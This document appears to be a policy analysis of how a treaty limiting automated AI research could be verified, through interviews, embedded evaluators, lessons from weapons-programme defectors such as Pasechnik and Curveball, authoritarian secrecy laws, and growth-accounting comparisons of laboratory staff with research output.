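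Staff could rehearse names, official procedures and anything in the declaration. They would have more trouble rehearsing the reasons, mistakes and disagreements behind an experiment, particularly one that inspectors picked that morning. But AI agents could make coaching much easier than it was in Iraq. A model that had run the experiments could write each employee a consistent set of memories, including plausible arguments with colleagues, and test them on it every evening. Preparing 40 people to discuss ten experiments each would be feasible, but preparing them for any of several thousand would be much harder, so inspectors should choose from the full experiment log.

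Inspectors should also interview people whom nobody would think to coach, because someone can contradict a declaration without knowing anything about AI research. A support engineer may remember who called for help during the outage, and an assistant who arranges meetings may know that the weekly planning session stopped in March.

### Asking about work without learning its secrets

Most of these questions are about who did what and when, so inspectors can ask them without learning how an algorithm works. They could refer to experiments by number. The engineer could then say that she expected experiment 212 to beat the previous one and that it did worse, without describing what she had changed. If her answer required technical detail, she could ask to stop so that both sides could agree on a different wording.

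Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow scope agreed in advance, as with the questions for whistleblowers. But a company that knows the exact questions can rehearse its answers. The two sides could instead agree on the topics and on what inspectors may not ask, and let the inspectors choose the experiments, dates and follow-up questions.

Even answers about procedure leak information about the company. If ten researchers mention that most of their recent experiments failed, a competitor learns that the company is in difficulty. The number of teams and the names of the people on each could reveal where it is investing. Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar compromise, in which inspectors get enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run but not enough to see what tasks the company is working on. A company would have to tolerate some leakage of this kind, and might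 do so more readily if its rivals faced the same questions.

Choosing the interviewers is also difficult. Only someone who knows AI research well can tell a vague answer from an evasive one, but that person can also learn the most from an accidental disclosure. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries as interviewers. They would have less reason to pass secrets to a rival government, although a competitor might still offer them a job. A treaty could bar them from working for an AI company for several years afterwards.

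Article IX asks the inspectorate to keep as much sensitive information as possible out of its reports to the treaty's Executive Council. After the sample interview, the interviewers could report that five of the eight researchers could not explain experiments that the declaration attributed to them, without naming the researchers or describing the experiments. The other government would then have to trust the interviewers' judgement, which would be easier if it had helped to choose some of them.

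### Evaluators inside the companies

An inspector who works at a laboratory every day can learn things that visitors miss. Scher proposes placing full-time auditors in high-risk organisations, and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident auditor would know the laboratory's normal routine and would notice if a team stopped meeting. Staff could also talk to the auditor over lunch without anyone requesting an interview, which would attract less attention than visiting an inspector's office.

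In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded outside evaluators. These arrangements would be voluntary and involve no foreign government. To help verify limits on automation, the evaluators would have to be working inside the companies and free to question any employee without a manager present. Access to models would let them test what a system can do, but they would still have to question staff to learn who decides what it works on.

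Staff would also need to know that they could answer safely. After OpenAI's disputed dismissal of Tomek Korbak, its contact for METR, they will probably want written permission to speak openly to an evaluator and a promise that the company will not ask what they said.

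## Defectors, informants and the limits set by authoritarian secrecy

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades. Western governments had no right to question Soviet scientists, and they learned the scale of the programme only when one of the scientists defected during a business trip. Defectors have exposed several other secret weapons programmes. Their cases help to show when insiders in a closed state can talk, and how they suffer for it.

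### A programme with 25,000 employees

The Convention bans the development and production of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. When the Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, Soviet leaders had just decided to expand their programme. They gave much of the new work to Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 institutes and production plants worked on the weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military facilities. *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993) reports that Biopreparat had 25,000 employees in the 1980s.

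Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. In his first interview, he told Urban that nobody had directly explained why his institute existed. He said he had worked out its purpose from top-secret documents and learned only after defecting that the work violated the Biological Weapons Convention. He had spent years developing plague weapons and had a motive to claim ignorance, but his account may be true. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had reported that the Convention was in force without printing the articles that said what it banned.

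Biopreparat told its staff different stories depending on their clearance. It told most of them that their institute did civilian work, which was true of about 15 per cent of the work. It told others that they were developing defences against biological attack. Only people with "F clearance" officially knew about the weapons. At Vector, a large virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 employees had this clearance. Many of the rest may have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for.

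The KGB also gave the scientists a reason to stay loyal. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Zilinskas (2016) writes that the former weapons scientists he helped to interview had all attended briefings where the KGB said the United States had an offensive programme too. Some found these briefings a crude appeal to patriotism. An AI laboratory's managers could tell their engineers the same thing about a foreign competitor, and the engineers would have no way to check.

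Western governments already suspected the Soviet Union of running a biological weapons programme, especially after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the defector Vladimir Pasechnik revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had thought.

His information took a long time to have any effect. Britain and the United States complained to Moscow in May 1990, but privately, to avoid weakening the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev denied everything. When Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, brought its draft reply to the Soviet foreign ministry, a deputy foreign minister said he knew none of it was true. Western experts visited some of the sites in 1991, and their hosts lied to them. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme and banned it in April 1992.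 Alibek defected that autumn and supplied much more detail.

Yeltsin's admission came two and a half years after Pasechnik defected. If automation made research ten times faster, as in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's scenario, a laboratory would do 25 years' worth of ordinary research in that time.

Even Yeltsin's government could not be sure the work had stopped. In August 1992 the British and American foreign ministers wrote to their Russian counterpart that parts of the programme were continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. A Russian deputy foreign minister admitted to Urban that his ministry did not really know what Biopreparat was doing, because the people there denied everything. When Urban visited Pasechnik's old institute that December, the new director said it had never been directly involved in making biological weapons, but another scientist whispered to Urban not to believe him.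 That scientist could have told inspectors much more in a private interview.

### Nerve agents, Iraq and Israel

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist, was responsible for counterintelligence at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons. In 1991 and 1992 he revealed in Russian newspapers that the institute had created a new class of nerve agents, now known as Novichoks, and had kept working on them while Moscow negotiated a ban on chemical weapons. The authorities arrested him in October 1992 and tried him in secret, but dropped the case in 1994 after protests in Russia and abroad. No treaty yet forbade the programme he exposed, because the Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until 1993. The convention's members added Novichoks to their list of controlled chemicals only in 2019, after a Novichok attack in the English city of Salisbury that Britain blamed on Russia.

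Hussein Kamel, the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan in August 1995 with his wife and children. The Iraqi government did not know what he would tell UN inspectors, so it had to assume that he would tell them everything. It admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons, and it led the inspectors to a chicken farm where they found more than half a million pages of documents, which it claimed Kamel had hidden. In February 1996 Kamel accepted a promise of pardon and returned to Iraq, where gunmen killed him within days.

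Democracies punish such disclosures too. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona, gave London's *Sunday Times* about 60 photographs of an underground plant that extracted plutonium for bombs. Western governments already believed Israel had nuclear weapons, but the photographs suggested it had many more than they thought. Just before the newspaper published the story in October 1986, an Israeli agent lured Vanunu from London to Rome, where her colleagues drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. A court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, Israel forbade him to leave the country or speak to foreigners without permission. Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he could not claim to be reporting a violation of it.

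| Secret | How long it held | Who knew | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme | 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the ban | Biopreparat had 25,000 staff, but few had full clearance | Pasechnik's defection, then Alibek's |
| Soviet and Russian Novichok agents | About 20 years | No reliable count | Mirzayanov's newspaper articles |
| Iraq's biological weapons | Four years of UN inspections | No reliable count | Purchase records, then Kamel's defection |
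| Israel's plutonium plant | Over 20 years | About 150 of Dimona's 2,700 staff could enter it | Vanunu's photographs |

Four of the five people in the table spoke only after leaving their country. The exception, Mirzayanov, published in Moscow during the unusually free years around the Soviet collapse. A government that can stop its researchers from leaving therefore prevents the situation in which insiders have most often talked.

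### Why these cases give no rate of detection

The table includes only secrets that came out, so it is not evidence that secret programmes usually leak within 20 years or so. The four programmes listed may be the only ones there were, or there may have been 40, with nine in ten still secret. The durations are also misleading, because the secrets that have lasted longest are missing.

South Africa shows how easily a case can escape notice. If President de Klerk had not disclosed the bombs it had dismantled, historians might still be arguing about whether they had existed. Some secrets have still not come out. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their history of the Soviet programme, call the present situation in Russia "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" because outsiders do not know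 what three military laboratories have done since 1992. Hundreds of people must know, but none has publicly said what the laboratories did.

Biopreparat's defection rate depends on whom one counts. Its 25,000 employees worked about 250,000 person-years in the 1980s and produced one known defector, or four per million person-years. That happens to match Grimes's estimate from three other conspiracies. But if the same share of staff had full clearance across Biopreparat as at Vector, only about 180 people officially knew the secret, and the rate was 140 times higher, at nearly 0.06 per cent a year. Both figures are too high for secret programmes in general, because they come from one that a defector exposed.

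### Curveball

An informant can also report a programme that does not exist. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who became known by the codename Curveball, arrived in Germany in 1999 and applied for asylum. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned him until September 2001. He said that Iraq made biological weapons in lorries so that inspectors would never find a fixed plant. He claimed that he had helped build the equipment, that the lorries docked at a site south-east of Baghdad, and that an accident there in 1998 had killed 12 technicians.

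The BND passed about 100 reports from him to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, but would not let the Americans question him. American analysts found his account detailed and technically plausible, and it fitted what they already believed about Iraq. They had several reasons for doubt:

- Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the lorries took. Analysts suggested that Iraq had put it there to deceive them.
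- His former boss told German officers in 2000 that there were no such lorries, as al-Janabi himself later recounted.
- A German official warned a senior CIA officer in 2002 that Curveball might be inventing his story. The CIA's leaders later said that this warning had not reached them.

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies, relying heavily on Curveball, declared with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, described the lorries to the UN Security Council and cited an eyewitness and three other sources. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of the three a fabricator, but nobody had withdrawn his report. UN inspectors visited Curveball's site within days of the speech, weeks before the invasion began on 20 March. They found the wall, and their samples contained no trace of biological weapons.

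CIA officers first questioned al-Janabi themselves in March 2004. When they showed him the images, he could not explain the wall. They also found that he had lost his job at the site in 1995, three years before the accident he said he had witnessed. The agency withdrew his reports that May. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made up the story to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

Iraq's earlier lies made the story easier to believe, and Kamel had done more than anyone to expose them. But when UN inspectors interviewed him in August 1995, he told them that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. In 2002 and 2003, American officials cited his defection as proof that Iraq hid things, but did not mention this claim, which turned out to be broadly correct. They rejected it and trusted the informant whose story fit their expectations.

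It would be easy to make a similar mistake with AI. An engineer might claim that agents were running a secret project on rented chips, moving to a different data centre every month. Finding nothing at one site would be consistent with her story, as it was with Curveball's. The Verifier should therefore ask an informant early for details that an inspection could disprove, such as an invoice number or the name of a colleague who was present. A government that plans to act on the informant's report should also be able to question her directly.

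Curveball had a reason to lie because he wanted to stay in Germany. MIRI's draft treaty offers informants asylum, which could tempt others to lie too. The draft protects only people who report in good faith, but liars will also claim good faith. Officials could reduce the temptation by basing asylum decisions on the danger the applicant faces, regardless of how valuable her information seems.

Governments have also planted false information. From the 1960s until 1971, the United States used double agents to mislead the Soviet Union about American biological weapons. After President Nixon ended the programme in 1969, the agents suggested that it was continuing in secret. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this may have strengthened a belief that helped to drive the Soviet programme. No known Soviet document mentions the deception, so its effect remains uncertain. If a state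 falsely led a rival to believe that its AI research was nearly automated, perhaps to seem stronger, it could similarly drive the rival to pursue its own programme.

An investigator with many sources is harder to deceive. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, its intelligence officers questioned prisoners of war who had worked at Soviet military sites. One officer used their answers to list seven institutes around Moscow and Leningrad that were supposedly developing biological weapons. Zilinskas judges that some of what the prisoners said was wrong but much of it was worthwhile. The Verifier in an AI treaty could get a similar range of accounts from routine visits instead of relying on a single defector.

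### How a closed state keeps people silent

Compartmentalisation limits how many people know anything worth reporting, as at Vector and Dimona, and surveillance discourages those who do from reporting it. Every Biopreparat institute had two KGB departments, which handled security, kept the secret documents and controlled all communications. Baker and colleagues note that a violator could confine the work to a small group of vetted, closely watched people, and might do so for ordinary security reasons. Laboratories that fear theft already screen and monitor their staff, so inspectors could not treat such measures as a sign of cheating.

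China has laws against most of the ways an AI researcher might inform a foreign body. Its State Secrets Law covers science and technology. People with access to state secrets need permission to travel abroad, and the authorities must refuse it if they think the trip would endanger national security. After these people leave their jobs, the rules still restrict where they may work and whether they may travel during a "declassification period". A 2024 revision of the law introduced "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could still cause harm if they leaked. An official could easily put the approval records for a training run in that category.

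China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers more than state secrets. It forbids illegally providing foreign organisations with any documents or data related to national security and interests, and does not define those interests. The authorities can stop a citizen from leaving the country if they believe she might endanger national security abroad. Citizens must report suspected espionage, and since 2022 the Ministry of State Security has offered rewards of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) or more for the most valuable tips. A Chinese engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors without permission would therefore risk being reported by colleagues, who could be paid for doing so.

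In China, anyone who illegally supplies state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally faces five to ten years in prison, and in the gravest cases life imprisonment or death. In 2016 Chinese state television announced that a court had sentenced Huang Yu, a computer technician, to death for selling secret documents to a foreign spy agency. His wife and brother-in-law, who also handled secret material, went to prison for five and three years respectively. Unlike Huang, a treaty informant would not be selling secrets for money, but the law has no exception for reporting a treaty violation. An engineer who remembered his case would consider the risk to her family before reporting one.

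Chinese AI researchers also face less formal travel limits. In February 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. The following month, *The Information* reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek could not travel freely because the company was holding their passports. These reports rely on unnamed sources and do not show how many people the limits affect. But even a short interview after each trip would make it risky for a researcher to meet an inspector at a foreign conference.

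### The Huawei allegations

Some people in China do speak out about AI laboratories. In July 2025 an anonymous author who claimed to work for Huawei published a long account on GitHub, an American code-sharing website. AIWI, the Berlin charity for AI whistleblowers, summarised it in English. The author alleged that one Huawei team had repeatedly taken models trained by the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek and passed them off as its own work on Huawei's Pangu models, while another team struggled to train its models from scratch on Huawei's own chips. The first team had allegedly trained one model on "dirty data" to remove traces of its origin.

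Outsiders could compare the story with some technical evidence. The group HonestAGI had found that the internal parameters of one Pangu model had a correlation of 0.927 with those of an Alibaba model, while correlations between similar models are usually below 0.7. This suggests that Huawei did not train the model independently, but it cannot show who decided to copy Alibaba's model or why. Huawei said only that it had consulted open-source code, which is common practice. Nobody has publicly confirmed the author's identity.

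The allegations are encouraging for human-source verification because they concern who really did a laboratory's research, and a Verifier would want to know the same thing about automation. They also show that laws and surveillance do not silence everyone. But the author accused a company of cheating other Chinese companies, and hoped that Huawei's chips would one day match those of the American company Nvidia. A person could publish all this out of patriotism, whereas telling a foreign inspectorate that the Chinese government was breaking a treaty would take a different kind of courage.

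Writers in the 1960s disagreed about whether dictatorships would produce fewer informants than democracies. Some of those Portnoy cites thought dictatorships would produce more, because more people had reason to resent the system. Others pointed out that a state could choose fanatical patriots for secret work, though such people are rarely the most creative scientists. Screening can fail even for an institute's director, as it did with Pasechnik, who said he defected out of disgust with his work. Automation would make screening easier, since a state that needs only five researchers can choose loyal ones and rely on AI agents for creativity.

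### Would joining a treaty open a closed state?

Rotblat thought that a dictatorship joining a treaty would have to accept monitoring offices, and that these would greatly reduce the chance of an undetected violation because a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. He also expected many scientists to have a social conscience even under a dictatorship, especially if reporting became a legal duty.

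One objection to Rotblat's idea is that a state can sign a treaty and still intimidate its people. The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositary governments, and it violated the treaty throughout. But the Convention had no inspectors or reporting offices, so the Soviet case was not a fair test of the idea. Iraq in 2002 and 2003 was a better test, and most of the scientists whom inspectors approached there refused private interviews. However, Iraq was under threat of invasion and had not negotiated its obligations. A government that joined an AI treaty voluntarily might put less pressure on its staff, at least while it was complying.

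According to AIWI's summary, Harack and colleagues argue that a state can control who is available for interview, intimidate potential whistleblowers or secure their loyalty, and manipulate what they know. They conclude that these weaknesses limit the value of whistleblower programmes in sensitive areas such as national security. However, the protections treaty designers have proposed would not all fail in the same way.

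Compulsory routine visits would probably work best under authoritarian secrecy, because they hide who has reported something. The Verifier could also tell each visitor what the treaty forbids, which Pasechnik said he had never known. At Vector, it could have asked the 4,170 people without F clearance to describe their equipment and compared their answers with the official account. But the visits cover only the people the state sends, and would reach nobody at an undeclared site. Even without knowing who had talked, the state's security service could also question all the visitors afterwards and threaten their relatives in general terms ("we will find out").

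Interviews abroad would take an employee out of reach of the local police. Blix wanted to interview Iraqi scientists abroad but never did, and the travel limits in China suggest that a government would strongly resist such interviews. If only suspected witnesses travelled, their departure would mark them as informants. A treaty could instead require every senior researcher to spend a week abroad each year at a joint technical meeting, with a private interview as a routine part of the programme. If spouses and children could come too, researchers who wanted to stay abroad could do so. A closed state would see this as an annual invitation to defect and would probably demand that families stay at home.

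Asylum is the weakest of the three, because it cannot help an employee who is still in her home country and does not guarantee her safety abroad. Israel seized Vanunu in Europe, and Iraq persuaded Kamel to return. Asylum matters most as a supplement to travel, because someone who is abroad and afraid can then risk telling the whole story.

### Equal rules, unequal knowledge

Suppose an AI treaty gave American and Chinese inspectors identical rights to receive reports, and each country had one suspect laboratory where 287 people would know about a violation. For illustration, assume that each American employee has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the violation in a year and each Chinese employee, who has more to fear, a 0.1 per cent chance. In the simple leak model, the chance of at least one report within a year would be 94 per cent in the United States and 25 per cent in China.

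If each government starts out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that the other is violating the treaty, and a year passes without a report of a violation, China's estimate should fall to about 0.3 per cent, ignoring false reports, but the American estimate should fall only to 3.8 per cent. Even if both countries had complied, China would have much better evidence of the other's compliance. The American government might feel that it had given away information and got little in return, and might threaten to leave the treaty or attack a laboratory that had done nothing wrong.

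Portnoy accepted such a difference in his 1971 plan to ban missiles with several separately aimed warheads. He expected the United States to rely mainly on detecting Soviet missile tests from a distance, and the Soviet Union to rely mainly on American openness, since it could read congressional debates, budget requests, procurement contracts and the press. An AI treaty could also combine methods, but research automation can't be detected from a distance as a missile test can. The American side would need better access inside Chinese laboratories to make up for the missing reports.

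Closed states have often answered such requests by demanding exact reciprocity. In September 1992, Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological facilities. Russia insisted on settling detailed rules before anyone could enter its military laboratories, and asked to see American medical research units overseas. The visits ended in 1994 without any access to the main military sites, and the talks collapsed soon afterwards. American companies would probably object too if foreign inspectors could hold 20 interviews a month in San Francisco and American inspectors could hold 200 in Hangzhou.

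The treaty could include a rule that applies to both sides but affects them differently. For example, it could let a party hold extra random interviews in any country where staff had submitted no reports for a year, not even trivial ones. An open laboratory would usually produce a few complaints and so avoid the extra interviews. A government might tell employees to submit harmless complaints, but each complaint would give the Verifier a reason to talk to someone.

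Other countries would have even less information. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state with a weak intelligence service could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has an interest in catching the other. This would work less well if one of the two could see much more than the other, and it would fail if both had secretly agreed to ignore the rules.

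### A classified project in a democracy

The American advantage in openness depends on AI research staying in commercial companies. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or surpasses people at every task. If the government moved the most advanced research into such a programme, the researchers who could act as witnesses would work under secrecy rules much more like China's.

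Americans with access to classified information must already report private foreign travel in advance and get it approved. Many agree to lifelong government review of anything they publish about their work. They can take complaints to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but if they go to a foreign inspector, they face prosecution under the Espionage Act.

The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and kept its purpose from the public until the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Most workers never knew what they were making, and Harry Truman received a full briefing only after he became president. But the Soviet Union learned far more than American voters did, because Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, separately passed it details of the bomb. They did not want the United States to have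 a monopoly. A treaty body that relied only on lawful reports from a classified project might similarly know less than a rival's spies.

If a classified AI project cut the number of American witnesses from 287 to 30 and each witness's yearly chance of reporting to 0.1 per cent, a violation would have only a 3 per cent chance of producing a report each year. After a year without a report, China's suspicion of a violation would fall only from 5 per cent to about 4.9 per cent. Neither country would then know much about the other, so their knowledge would be much more equal.

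Some difference would probably remain. Before an American project became secret, hundreds of engineers would know which of their colleagues had applied for security clearances, and journalists would notice when well-known researchers stopped publishing. Congress would have to vote on the funding, even if it hid the purpose. These signs would reveal that a project existed, but not whether people or AI agents were directing the research.

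If a treaty exempted classified work, either government could avoid the limit on automation by classifying the laboratory that broke it. Drafters may still be tempted to include an exemption, because neither government would want foreign inspectors near its classified work. Without one, researchers with security clearances would have to make the same routine visits as everyone else, and the American security services would probably object to that as strongly as their Chinese counterparts.

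## Comparing staff numbers with research output

A government can count a rival's researchers even if none of them will talk, and compare that count with the research they produce. If a laboratory's output grows much faster than its staff and computing can explain, AI systems may be doing part of the research. This comparison doesn't require a defector or endanger an informant, but the analyst has to know how much work a given number of people can do.

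### Hidden people and missing people

In Rotblat's scheme, scientists would keep a register of specialists in their field and watch for unexplained recruitment, university projects begun without proper justification, and large purchases of certain equipment. Such recruitment and projects are signs that a government has gathered people for secret work.

The sign of an automated laboratory is that it has fewer people than its work would normally require. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future has companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Rotblat's register would show 100 researchers in their usual jobs, with no disappearances or recruitment to explain. To detect the automation, an analyst would have to notice that at least 9,900 people who would normally be needed were absent.

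The company may never have hired these people, rather than having laid them off. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect human labour to become more valuable before automation is complete, as long as research still needs people for some tasks, such as setting its direction. A company close to full automation might therefore still be recruiting. Rotblat would have treated heavy recruitment as a possible sign of a secret project, but here it could wrongly reassure an analyst that the company is far from full automation.

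The register would still help find a small secret team. If a dozen well-known researchers left a laboratory for an affiliate that had published nothing, inspectors would want to know why. MIRI's draft treaty would allow inspectors to monitor researchers' employment, which amounts to keeping such a register.

### What to count

An analyst needs one measure of staff and one of output. The table lists the main candidates.

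| Measure | Who could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on the payroll | Tax authorities, auditors, inspectors | Leaves out contractors and affiliates |
| Contractors | Finance staff, the firms that supply them | An invoice may give a price but no number of people |
| Online job profiles | Anyone | People can leave out their employer or use a vague title |
| Authors of papers | Anyone | Misses people who do not publish |
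| Experiments | Inspectors with access to the logs | One may need a thousand times as much computing as another |
| Merged code, which a company has accepted into its software | Inspectors with access to the code records | AI makes low-value code cheap |
| Released models | Anyone who can test them | The company may hold back its best models |
| Published papers | Anyone | Companies keep valuable results secret |

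Chan and colleagues would count only AI researchers, broken down by team and seniority, and leave out people who build products on existing models or work in business roles such as marketing and legal. They consider this fairly easy, since HR departments already keep the records and outsiders can estimate some of the figures from sites such as LinkedIn. They would also record how performance varies among researchers, because a widening gap could mean those who use AI well are getting far more done than their colleagues.

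Output is harder to measure than staff numbers. The amount of merged code, for example, can overstate it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because much of the extra code would have little value. People also have to check the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

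Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase the amount of code only up to a limit. If researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needs both, then even instantaneous coding would let them finish only twice as many projects, with twice as much code. If the amount of code grew eightfold, either they would be writing code that they would not have bothered with before, or AI would be speeding up the other work too. An inspector would be much more interested in the second explanation.

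The result can depend on how output is measured. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. If staff and computing had stayed the same, an analyst would find output up to 2.8 times as high by counting coding activity, but 1.3 times as high by counting releases.

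Counting the agents' work doesn't solve the problem. By November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent labour for every human workday, up from 3.1 in mid-August. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), argues that such ratios are already uninformative or soon will be. Its example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, in which about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens (fragments of text). One person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all, but the volume of text is very weak evidence of how many mathematicians the agents replaced.

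### A worked example

Economists use a method called growth accounting to separate the causes of rising output. For a laboratory, a simple version is

output = A × staffᵃ × computeᵇ

The exponents a and b show how strongly output responds to staff and computing. If a is 0.5, doubling the staff multiplies output by the square root of two, or about 1.4. The factor A covers everything else, including better methods, better tools and work by AI. In 1956, the economist Moses Abramovitz described the equivalent figure for the American economy as a measure of ignorance.

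Suppose that over two years a laboratory's output rises 4 times, its staff 1.3 times and its computing 3 times. If a and b are both 0.5, A has grown by a factor of

4 ÷ (1.3⁰·⁵ × 3⁰·⁵) = 4 ÷ 1.97 = 2.0

The laboratory produces twice as much as its extra staff and computing can explain. But if a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, so that computing matters far more than people, the result is

4 ÷ (1.3⁰·¹ × 3⁰·⁹) = 4 ÷ 2.76 = 1.45

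The same equation can estimate how many people are missing. If A did not change, the staff would have had to grow by a factor of (4 ÷ 3ᵇ)^(1/a) to produce the output. The table applies this to a laboratory that had 200 researchers at the start and has 260 now.

| a | b | Growth in A | Researchers needed | Missing researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 830 | 570 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1,070 | 810 |
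| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1,570 | 1,310 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 10,700 | 10,400 |

As a falls, the unexplained growth shrinks but the number of missing researchers rises, because each additional researcher would have contributed less. If a were 0.1, two analysts could correctly describe the same laboratory as having either a modest 45 per cent unexplained growth or more than 10,000 missing researchers.

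Errors in measuring output matter just as much. If half of the laboratory's apparent output was padding, its real output only doubled, and with a and b both at 0.5, staff and computing would account for the whole increase.

The equation may also have the wrong form. It assumes that a laboratory can make up for a shortage of people with more computing. If every experiment needed fixed amounts of staff time and computing, the 30 per cent growth in staff would have limited output to 1.3 times its earlier level, and the unexplained factor would be 3.1.

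### Why nobody knows the exponents

To measure a and b separately, an economist would need periods when a laboratory's staff and computing changed independently. AI companies have mostly increased both at once, so their records contain few such periods.

Estimates of how much faster staff must work to double the pace of progress differ widely. Anthropic estimated that the boost to its staff's productivity would have to be about ten times larger than the one it had observed, which implies a speed-up of about 40 times. Ryan Greenblatt disputes this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that about 5 times would be enough. If computing stayed constant, the first figure would imply an a of about 0.19 and the second about 0.43. Neither side expressed its estimate in terms of a, but these two values span a good part of the range in the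 table.

A treaty could improve on this by having companies give the Verifier past records of staff, computing and results for many separate teams. Some of these teams would have gained people but not chips, or chips but not people. The records would have to date from before AI did much of the work, or the estimate would mix the effect of the staff with the effect of their AI agents.

### The assessment inside Anthropic

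The closest thing so far to a full comparison is METR's study of Anthropic, which its researchers worked on for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they reviewed staffing data, the computing used for training, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. An inspector under a treaty might not get as much access.

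They measured output by scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In September, Anthropic had still reported no sustained doubling of its pace.

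Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. METR also cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

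Finding the cause was harder still. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models did not explain the acceleration. Its tentative estimate was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. Karthik Tadepalli objected that this left out another kind of computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the chips that researchers use to test ideas. He uses an equation from Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

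labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

If research computing stayed the same, labour (including work by AI) would have to grow about 3.5 times to double the pace, but if computing grew in step with labour, both would only have to double. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers became faster would have a strong incentive to give them more computing to match. On that assumption, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

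Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit for progress. If Anthropic bought extra chips because its agents had produced more ideas worth testing, one could credit the resulting progress to the chips or to the agents. A treaty that used such a comparison would have to specify beforehand which to credit. Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules that restrict research computing, which inspectors could also check more easily than the origin of an idea.

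Other readers can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. A company under treaty inspection would have the same reasons to withhold such information from a rival country.

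### Anthropic's index of automation

Anthropic also publishes a more direct measure, its R&D Automation Index, which estimates what share of the company's research and development AI carries out at each level of independence. It uses a six-level scale, on which AL stands for automation level:

- AL0: AI is not involved.
- AL3, "AI collaborates": AI does large parts of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the parts together.
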